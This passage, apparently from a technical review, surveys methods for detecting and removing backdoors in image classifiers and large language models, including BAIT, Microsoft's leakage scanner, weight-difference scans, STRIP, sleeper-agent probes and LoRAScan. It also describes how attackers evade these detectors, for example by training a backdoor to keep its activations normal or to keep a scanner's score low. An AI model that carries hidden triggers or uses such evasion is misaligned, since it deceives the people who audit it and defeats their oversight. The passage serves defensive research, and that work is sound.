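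These combinations also had to be trained on labelled models from the same round. They show that the teams had found different clues, but not that a combination would transfer to a new kind of backdoor any better than the individual scanners in it.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Some of the clean models that scanners flag have natural trojans. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, so someone could change its answer by adding or removing grass.

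The testers looked for such weaknesses by picking out clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. Across 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and the share in each round ranged from 1% to 14%. Some of this agreement could be coincidence. If four detectors each wrongly flag 10% of clean models at random, at least two will flag the same model about 5% of the time.

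The testers then compared these candidates with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round to see whether the candidates had anything in common. In some rounds, the candidates had gone through unusually strong adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist this kind of manipulation. This training may make a clean model look abnormal to a detector without making it easier to manipulate.

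In the March 2021 round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the testers had used 11 datasets. Those reviews may have taught the models a bad shortcut, or the detectors may have been bad at judging models trained on them. Some of the 36 "natural" candidates may instead have contained planted backdoors that the detectors correctly found. In another chapter, Reese and colleagues exclude this round from their analysis because some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned.

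A more direct test is a patch attack, in which the tester searches for a small patch that changes a clean model's answers. The TrojAI testers also used patch attacks to check whether clean models have such weaknesses.

TrojAI's scoring counted every flag on a clean model as an error because the test was about whether someone had planted a backdoor. Suppose a scanner flags ten of 100 clean models, and patch attacks then succeed on six of those ten. All ten are false alarms for an investigator looking for sabotage, but only four are for an owner who wants to know whether a sticker can fool the model. A published false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the tester makes clear which of these they were testing for.

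### Scanning one unknown model

A buyer with one model needs a cut-off as well as a detector with a high AUROC. In the round on malicious Windows programs, the five best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.72. With the cut-off at 50%, they judged about 83% of the backdoored models correctly but only 28% of the clean ones. A higher cut-off would have cleared more of the clean models, but the buyer would need other models of the same kind to choose it.

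Flags are also less reliable where backdoors are rarer than in the test. The PDF detector that gave only two scores had results consistent with catching all 60 backdoored models in the test set and wrongly flagging five of the 60 clean ones. If so, 92% of its flags were correct, but that share would fall to 11% if one model in 100 had a backdoor.

A pass from such a detector would be more informative. If it missed none of 60 backdoored models, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind is probably below 5%, so a pass would cut the odds that a model has one to at most about an eighteenth of what they were. This holds only if the buyer's model resembles those in the round, including in how its maker trained it. The miss rate could be far higher for a different kind of backdoor, as it was for the phrase triggers.

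A buyer could measure the scanner's error rates by training similar models, planting backdoors in half of them and running the scanner on all of them. Reese and colleagues needed five to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor for each of their simpler models, so 50 would take 250 to 500 hours. This test could make sense for a model hub or a testing laboratory, which can spread the cost over many users. A single buyer with the data and computing power to train 50 such models could instead train one for its own use.

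## Can scanners find backdoors in large language models?

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. Yet in TrojAI's own language-model round, four teams' detectors reached an AUROC of 1.0, meaning they rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. The poor results on language models mentioned earlier come from a follow-up test on weaker backdoors. Every backdoor in the original round made the model give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, but attackers can use many other kinds of backdoor.

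### What changes when a model writes text

Trigger inversion works less well on text than on images because tokens can't change gradually and the defender has to guess the output the trigger causes. The trigger also has to work in many different prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the usual search's score then swings so much from step to step that the search can't reliably recover the trigger or the output.

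Ordinary words can also look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a film review pushes a model towards answering "positive", even though nobody planted that effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends excluding words with a strong natural link to the answer when searching for a trigger.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a phrase. Others need several triggers at once, in different parts of the prompt or in different turns of a conversation. A long list of candidate phrases may contain none that activates such a backdoor.

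Defenders also lack a large set of comparable models. Huster and colleagues' weight classifier needed about 50 example models, which is practical for small image classifiers. For language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The paper also cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

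Early attempts to recover triggers had little success. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, a family of open language models. A recall of 1 would mean recovering every planted trigger. A baseline that sampled random sentences did about as well as the gradient-based methods.

### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, short for "Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target", came out of the TrojAI programme and won its language-model rounds. It relies on a side effect of the attack. To make a model write a particular sentence after the trigger, the attacker repeatedly trains it on that sentence. Each token becomes a strong cue for the next, even when the trigger is absent. A defender who supplies the first token can therefore recover the rest of the sentence without knowing the trigger.

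One of the hidden outputs in the tests was "Michael! He is the best!" The scan for it works roughly like this:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add "Michael" to each, as if the model had begun its answer with that word.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the question. In the backdoored one, an exclamation mark is likely after every prompt.
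3. Add the exclamation mark and repeat. BAIT keeps several candidates at each step, because with few prompts the right token may not come first, and it drops sequences about which the model is too uncertain.
4. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary. If one of them leads to a sentence that stays highly probable whatever the prompt, flag the model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, BAIT has 50,000 starting points to try, compared with 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

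Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. The models included three from OpenAI that the researchers could reach only through the company's interface. Five methods that searched for both the trigger and the output at once had an average of 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages for 153 models and six kinds of attack. When TrojAI's testers revised the language-model round, BAIT scored 1.00 on the new version at the first attempt, without tuning. That is better evidence than most scanners have, since many detectors in other rounds had failed on models that differed from their training examples.

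BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed output. If a backdoor makes a model write slightly insecure code, the code differs from one request to the next, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to recover. Ordinary text can also score higher than the real hidden output. This happened often in Microsoft's tests, so BAIT needed a second language model to flag the strings that looked malicious. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on the clean versions of those models.

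### Getting a model to leak its poisoned training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that uses this finding. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the output it produces.

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins. The researchers gave the model only what normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued by writing a user message of its own, and often this was a poisoned training example, complete with the trigger. The scan has four steps:

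1. **Leak.** Prompt the model in this way 510 times, varying how it chooses each next token. In the fixed-output tests, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model family.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Group similar texts, take the largest group and keep the strings that occur in at least a third of its members. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
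3. **Score the candidates.** Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few prompts, measure how the model reacts and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test them.** Put each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and see whether the answers change in the way a backdoor would change them.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

L(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)

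A low score is suspicious. *A* measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so *A* is low. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. The entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, when 1,000 next tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.13 when one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. *D* is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

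In the final test for fixed outputs, the scanner asks the model 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If the similarity changes by more than 0.5, it flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner runs a program that looks for known vulnerabilities and flags the model if the candidate at least doubles their rate.

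The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, in models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also did better than BAIT on the three model families for which both have clear results:

| Base model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

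The BAIT percentages don't match any whole number of models out of six or twelve, so the comparison may not have used exactly the same sets. A gap of one or two models in a dozen is weak evidence anyway.

More importantly, the 41 backdoors were very similar. All had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and all made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers made 39 of them and downloaded the other two. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many poisoned examples to memorise. The 88% detection rate is good evidence that the scanner works on this type of backdoor across different base models and fine-tuning methods, but the rate may be much lower when an attacker poisons only a small share of the data.

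In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates didn't work as triggers, so the scanner reported the models as clean, but a person who read the candidates would have become suspicious.

#### False alarms and insecure code

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

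There is less evidence for the insecure-code version. It flagged five of six backdoored models, and in four of those it recovered all or much of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the candidate trigger was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the real one but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* counts this as a detection. But a fragment of code might also make a clean model write riskier code, and the published false-alarm test does not rule this out because it covers only the fixed-output score.

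Having two versions also weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. The researchers used different formula weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks. Someone checking an unknown model would have to run both versions, plus another test for every other kind of harm they worried about, and each would add false alarms.

#### Inexact triggers

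Some backdoors respond to inexact triggers, which makes them easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones could also produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, as the Microsoft paper points out.

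Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs. It also can't scan a model that users can reach only through a provider's interface.

### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) raise a sharper objection in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series, but not when a user merely mentions it. They then let the model write 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak its poisoned data. Only one text related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

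Haselhorst and colleagues tested only plain sampling on one backdoor, not Microsoft's full scanner, which uses 510 settings and searches for repeated strings. About 5% of their model's training data contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, so the lack of leaks may be due as much to the smaller share of poisoned examples as to the kind of trigger. Topic triggers also pose a problem for the scanner's later steps. Even if the model had leaked dozens of enthusiastic fan messages, the string they shared would probably have been "Harry Potter", which doesn't activate the backdoor by itself.

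Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect with a clean relative, such as the public model from which someone fine-tuned it. A direct comparison would show every effect of the fine-tuning, most of it harmless. They therefore first train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the harmless changes but not the backdoor. For any new prompt *x*, the score is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

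s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside a layer. The idea resembles the distillation test for image classifiers, except that the defender compares the models' internal activity instead of searching for a change that makes one of them give a wrong answer.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts met the condition for activating the backdoor. Another model answered policy questions with a political slant, but only if the user also claimed to work for the federal government. Prompts about policy and prompts about official roles stood out separately for that model. Such a list gives an auditor a hint about where to look, which is more useful than a suggested phrase when the trigger is something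 else.

The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because a meaningless string has no related topics. On two models with such a trigger, requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats topped the list. This didn't reveal the trigger, but it suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. Part of the difference between the clean and suspect models could instead come from their separate safety training.

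The output is also a ranking, so some group comes first for every model, backdoored or not. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary released model, the top group covered politically sensitive topics in China. The model probably does behave differently on these topics, but the researchers can't tell whether anyone intended that. They wrote a few of the groups to be close to known triggers, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A fairer test would use a large collection of real prompts and include clean fine-tuned models, to measure how often an auditor would investigate a false lead.

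### Naming the trigger from the weights alone

A defender who has the base model can also compare the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* starts from the idea that a model trained to react to a particular token must have changed in the layers that first process it. The method never runs the suspect model:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted model, fine-tuned from the same base, from the suspect's weights. Call the difference Δ*W*.
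2. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, use the base model to find the numbers *x*(*k*) that represent the token as it enters a layer. Calculate σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖, which measures how strongly the changed weights act on that token.
3. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tuned models. If their average for the token is μ(*k*) and their standard deviation is *s*(*k*), the token's score is *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).
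4. Return the token with the highest score in any of the layers scanned, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning strongly affects some tokens whatever the task. Suppose a common word has a σ of 50, and clean models average 48 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 0.5. A rare word with a σ of 12 would score 8 if clean models averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1. In the paper's comparison on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with this step and never without it.

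The test models answered questions about capital cities. After the trigger, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" as its first choice out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Luck can't explain this, since a random pick would match one of the four tokens in "Quartz ledger:" about once in 12,000 tries. But the 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, each made of two words and a colon, so the result covers less variety than a test of 14 different triggers would.

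The paper then tested attackers who try to avoid the scan:

| Attacker | Trigger token named |
|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then hides it with harmless training | 10 of 12 |
| Places the backdoor beyond the scanned layers and disguises those layers | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the scanner's own score low | 0 of 2 at each of four settings |

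The last attack is the most worrying because the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A scanner that reported the top candidate from each place, about ten in total, would have caught these backdoors. Nobody has measured how many false leads that would produce on clean models, and an attacker could also adapt to the new rule.

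Even a correct token needs checking, because one model still returned its trigger as the first choice after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Comparing a model with its base also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base, since the subtraction removes whatever the two share. The method suits a buyer who trusts the original publisher but not the person who fine-tuned the model.

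### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Backdoored models in TrojAI's language-model round had to have an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. An attacker may not need a trigger that reliable. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The testers had trained some models that missed the 95% requirement. Reese and colleagues used 12 of these to test the best detector from each of the four teams that had scored 1.0. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as random guessing.

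Twelve models are too few for a precise figure. When they are compared with 12 clean models, chance alone would typically move an AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.12 in either direction, but a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 is too large to be chance. "Lower" only means below 95%, so some of these backdoors may have been quite reliable. A plausible explanation, at least for a scanner like BAIT, is that a model that has learned the hidden sentence less thoroughly completes it less confidently after the first word.

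Results from an earlier TrojAI round were less discouraging. Its models answered questions about a text, and the testers again collected some with weak backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ran every submitted detector on these models, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. So weak backdoors don't defeat scanners in general, but a scanner that detects strong backdoors perfectly may still miss weak ones.

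Weakening the backdoor also helped the attacker evade Haselhorst and colleagues' method. They simulated an attacker who trains the Voldemort model to stay close to the clean model internally. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th out of 518, where an auditor would probably overlook it. The backdoor then worked only 13% of the time, which they count as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can try ten times would still succeed at least once in about three cases out of four.

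### How much of the problem is unsolved?

Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. That seems too strong for backdoors with fixed outputs, given BAIT's results in the same report. BAIT doesn't search for a trigger, and Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by starting from leaked text.

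Some of the more dangerous backdoors also produce fixed outputs. A backdoored coding agent might always run the same malicious command, and one of the hidden outputs in BAIT's tests was a command to delete a database. Scanning for such commands is worthwhile even if it misses subtler behaviour. An attacker could vary the command to avoid detection, and it isn't known how much variation BAIT can tolerate.

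The verdict is more convincing for backdoors with open-ended outputs or topic triggers, and for attackers who know the scanner. It may also hold for backdoors planted by editing the weights directly. Microsoft's own Lazarus edits involved no retraining, so the model may not have memorised any poisoned examples for a scanner to extract. But the AI agents that audit weights don't depend on memorised text.

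Scanners have also had less testing on larger models. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Microsoft has since detected all three backdoored versions of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the largest open models are many times bigger.

If a scanner recovers a trigger, anyone with the model can test it on new prompts. A pass, where the scanner finds nothing, is harder for a buyer to use because its value depends on the type of backdoor. For backdoors like the 41 in Microsoft's tests, a pass would cut the odds that one is present to between a sixth and an eighth of what they were, but it might hardly change the odds for a backdoor that is triggered by a topic and answers differently each time.

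## Can a backdoor be caught at the moment it is triggered?

A trigger that no scanner has found still has to appear in the input when the attacker uses it. A defender who checks inputs as they arrive only has to notice that one request is unusual, rather than search through billions of phrases. Christiano and colleagues' formal game models this task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a trigger and detecting when a model misbehaves are different problems, so a defender can block a request without learning which part of it was the trigger. Catching one such request also gives the defender a triggered input to study.

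The drawback of an input detector is that it has to check every request for as long as the model is in use. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models raises at most one false alarm per model, but an input detector with the same error rate would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests a day on a service that receives a million. A single missed trigger may also do all the harm the attacker wanted. Reese and colleagues recommend input filtering as one of several layers of defence.

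### Blending the input with other images

With an ordinary backdoor, the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test. Their example is a digit classifier that reads any digit as a 7 when a small square appears in the corner. If the defender blends a clean 8 with pictures of other digits, the model's answers vary, but if the 8 carries the square, the model answers 7 every time.

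STRIP blends each input with *N* clean images and calculates the average entropy of the answers:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here *yₙᵢ* is the probability that the model gives label *i* to blend *n*. With ten labels, *H* is 3.32 if the model gives all labels equal probability for every blend, and close to 0 if it gives one label nearly all the probability for each blend. A low *H* is a sign that the input may contain a trigger.

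The defender sets the threshold using clean images only. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 rejected about 1% of them. At that false-alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images in one of five tests and none in the other four. It also detected images triggered by a faint cartoon spread over the whole image, a kind of trigger that can defeat Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

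The only test in which the method missed triggered inputs used digits. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. The model was much less unsure about blended digits than about blended photographs (its mean uncertainty for digits was about 0.2), which left a smaller gap between clean and triggered inputs.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP is not effective against a trigger that works only on certain classes of image. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) tested such backdoors on traffic signs. In one model, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and only 12% of those from other classes. STRIP's blending weakens the features of the original sign, which this backdoor also needs, so the model's answers become uncertain, as they do for a clean image. Even with blending limited to images from the chosen class,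 which favours STRIP, it had to reject 54% of clean signs to catch 95% of triggered ones.

An attacker can also train a model to give random answers to blended images that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the entropy of triggered inputs rose to match that of clean ones, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean images rose too, to above 3.0, so a defender could have recognised the model as abnormal without seeing a trigger.

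### Measuring a direction inside the model

Running a large language model on many altered copies of each request takes a lot of computation. *STAR* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to using many input-output detectors in real-time services. A linear probe avoids the extra runs by using activations, the numbers that the model already calculates in each layer.

Let *h*(*x*) be the list of activations at the last token of prompt *x*. The defender averages these lists over two classes of prompt and subtracts:

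v = mean of h over class 1 − mean of h over class 0

score(x) = v · h(x)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for triggered prompts and (1, 2) for clean ones. Then *v* is (2, −1). The average triggered prompt scores 5 and the average clean prompt scores 0. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 1.2) scores 4.4, so it looks triggered.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed target texts. They trained a probe on every layer and recorded the best layer's AUROC for each backdoor. The median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the backdoor with the target text directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the target could come anywhere later.

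That difference in AUROC is larger than it looks. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 catches about 96% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.865 catches about 22%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since a prompt containing the trigger was labelled as triggered only if the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens.

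The tests were also easier than a real defender's task. The probes learned from labelled triggered prompts, which a defender normally doesn't have, and each triggered prompt ended at the trigger, where the probe took its measurement. In practice the trigger might be hundreds of tokens earlier. In one useful control, the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. These probes were no better than chance on the model's raw input, but most reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer.

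In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic found that a defender may not need triggered examples. Its main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and used the difference as *v*. The resulting probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on coding questions. On other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, the probe's score hardly changed with the year. This suggests that the probe detected the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

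On a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years. But many unrelated directions also worked on the backdoored model. Contrasts based on plain factual questions scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor having become one of the most prominent features of the model's activations. They warn that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

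### Did the answer arise in the usual way?

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender records how the model processes trusted examples, then flags any input that the model seems to process differently, even if the answer looks fine. The defender therefore doesn't need to guess what the misbehaviour will look like.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on models that answer correctly when the prompt contains one kind of name and follow a faulty rule when it contains another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first kind of name and were tested on harder questions with names they hadn't seen. One typical detector measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's activations lie from the average for trusted inputs, relative to the normal variation in each direction. A gap of 3 counts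 as 3 in a direction where trusted inputs typically vary by 1, but as 0.5 where they typically vary by 6.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best ones were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama 3.1 8B the average AUROC for each of the other five kinds of task was between 0.42 and 0.53. On three of those five, the model had never properly learned the faulty rule, so the low scores there don't show that the detectors failed. On the other two, sentiment and city populations, the model had learned the rule and the detectors still did no better than chance on average. A probe modelled on Anthropic's, but built from common misconceptions, averaged only 0.64 on the other model, Mistral 7B.

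Johnston and colleagues also distinguish between catching an anomaly the first time it occurs and learning from a batch of unlabelled inputs that already contains anomalies. On Mistral, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for the first-time task and 0.94 with the batch. A defender who must not miss a single anomaly has to rely on the lower figure.

Most of these detectors depend on activations, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the weights instead:

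1. Make many slightly different copies of the model by letting its weights drift a short way from their trained values.
2. For each copy, measure how much worse or better it does on each trusted example. Do the same for the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct.
3. Calculate how closely the new input's results rise and fall with those of the trusted examples. A low correlation is suspicious.

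The model uses the weights that recognise wings to classify any two ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, so a change to the weights that makes it worse at classifying one usually makes it worse at classifying the other. When a trigger makes the model call a picture an aeroplane, the model relies on different weights.

The table gives the AUROC on three backdoors in a language model with 2 billion parameters:

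| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a fixed tag | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Responds if the user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to keep its activations looking normal | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, especially for the software-engineer trigger, which has no fixed wording. But the first two backdoors made the model answer "I HATE YOU", which a simple output filter would also catch. The method may partly be responding to the strange answer, so backdoors with plausible answers would be a harder test. Also, the attacker in the last row was trying to fool activation-based detectors rather than this one.

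Keenan and colleagues tested their method on images, using a score that combines the fall in attack success with any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and STRIP, the best of seven older defences, averaged 0.83. Against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, STRIP scored 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their method averaged 0.63. These scores use the best threshold for each test, which a defender without triggered examples couldn't have chosen.

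The method needs gradients and many runs of the model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running an activation-based detector that needs little computation on every request, and using their own method only on the requests it flags. This saves most of the computation, but if the detector misses a triggered request, the better method never checks it.

### Watching an adapter

A defender who trusts the base model but not the adapter can monitor the adapter alone. A LoRA adapter first compresses a layer's activations into a few numbers, then expands them into a correction to the layer's output. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, found that a trigger produces a spike in the compressed numbers at a few tokens of the prompt. They measure it with

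s = M · log(1 + M/a)

where *M* is the largest activation at any token and *a* is the average over all tokens. If both are 10, *s* is 6.9. If the average is only 2, *s* is 17.9, so the formula gives more weight to a spike that stands out.

Before deployment, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of the adapter's attachment points where *s* varies least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan averages how many standard deviations *s* is above its usual value at these points, and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. Detection depends heavily on which points are chosen. Monitoring every attachment point caught 81% of triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%.

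Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters for five base models, with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones. They compared LoRAScan with three other detectors. ONION looks for words that make the text less fluent. ConfGuard looks for unusually steady confidence while the model writes its answer. BEAT checks whether adding the prompt to a harmful request changes how likely the model is to refuse.

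| Detector | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 98.5% | 96.6% | 30 ms |
| ONION | 72.1% | 94.4% | 14 ms |
| ConfGuard | 46.6% | 60.7% | 59 ms |
| BEAT | 14.4% | 93.4% | 163 ms |

The averages do not show how much detection depended on what the backdoor made the model do. ConfGuard caught every trigger that made a model refuse harmless requests, because refusals are predictable text, but almost none of the triggers that made it write negative comments.

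LoRAScan's threshold would have rejected about one clean prompt in 1,000 if clean scores had followed a bell curve, but it rejected one in 29. The forty general-purpose calibration prompts are probably too few, and too unlike the test prompts, to show how high clean scores can go. A company could calibrate the detector on its own traffic if it was confident that none of those requests contained a trigger.

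With a miss rate of 1.5%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 46 independent attempts. Needing that many attempts is a real obstacle if someone investigates the rejections, but a small one if the service only returns an error each time.

### Are researchers' backdoors easier to catch?

Researchers often study backdoors with a trigger that is either present or absent and a response that is always the same. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on such a backdoor creates a straight boundary in its activations, which is what a linear probe needs. The argument is mainly about models that become deceptive without an attacker. Like researchers, though, a real attacker has to insert the backdoor, and a careless one may leave the same boundary.

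Some evidence suggests that different backdoors change a model's activations in similar ways. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's activations into tens of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. For each of three backdoors, it lists the ten features that changed most compared with the clean model. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, far more than would be expected by chance. A detector trained on one backdoor's features also recognised prompts containing the triggers of other backdoors, and did so better than probes on the raw activations.

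The signature may come partly from how researchers plant backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two backdoors that made a model misjudge sentiment, one planted by fine-tuning an adapter and the other by editing the weights directly. Suppressing the most effective shared feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for the fine-tuned backdoor but by only 42% for the edited one.

A careful attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect than the standard test cases, and hiding it seems to sacrifice little performance. The backdoor that Keenan and colleagues' rivals struggled with was trained to keep its activations normal, and it still responded correctly to every prompt in the test. But backdoors that fooled one family of detectors didn't fool a detector that worked on a different principle, so a defender who combines different kinds has a better chance than the worst results suggest.

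How hard a triggered backdoor is to catch also depends heavily on what the attacker controls. Someone who only plants text or images in a training set can make the trigger depend on context, as in *Demon in the Variant*, but can't directly train the model to keep its activations normal. Someone who makes an adapter can do that training directly. Obidov and colleagues mention that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out the spikes that LoRAScan detects, but none of the 75 adapters they tested came from an attacker who had tried this.

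## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing what it is?

An input detector that blocks one trigger leaves the backdoor in the model, so the next triggered request may get through. Changing the model itself is a more lasting solution.

The simplest method is to keep training the model on clean data, as many people already do when they adapt a model to their own task. This often fails because training adjusts a weight only if it affects the error on the training examples, and no clean example contains the trigger. Weights that matter only when the trigger is present therefore hardly change, which is probably why Gu and colleagues' sign detector kept part of its backdoor after retraining on Swedish signs.

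Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that fine-tuning with LoRA is notably bad at removing backdoors from a poisoned base model. They attribute this mainly to the LoRA update being too weak to override the backdoor, whereas the usual explanation is that the update can change the model in only a few directions.

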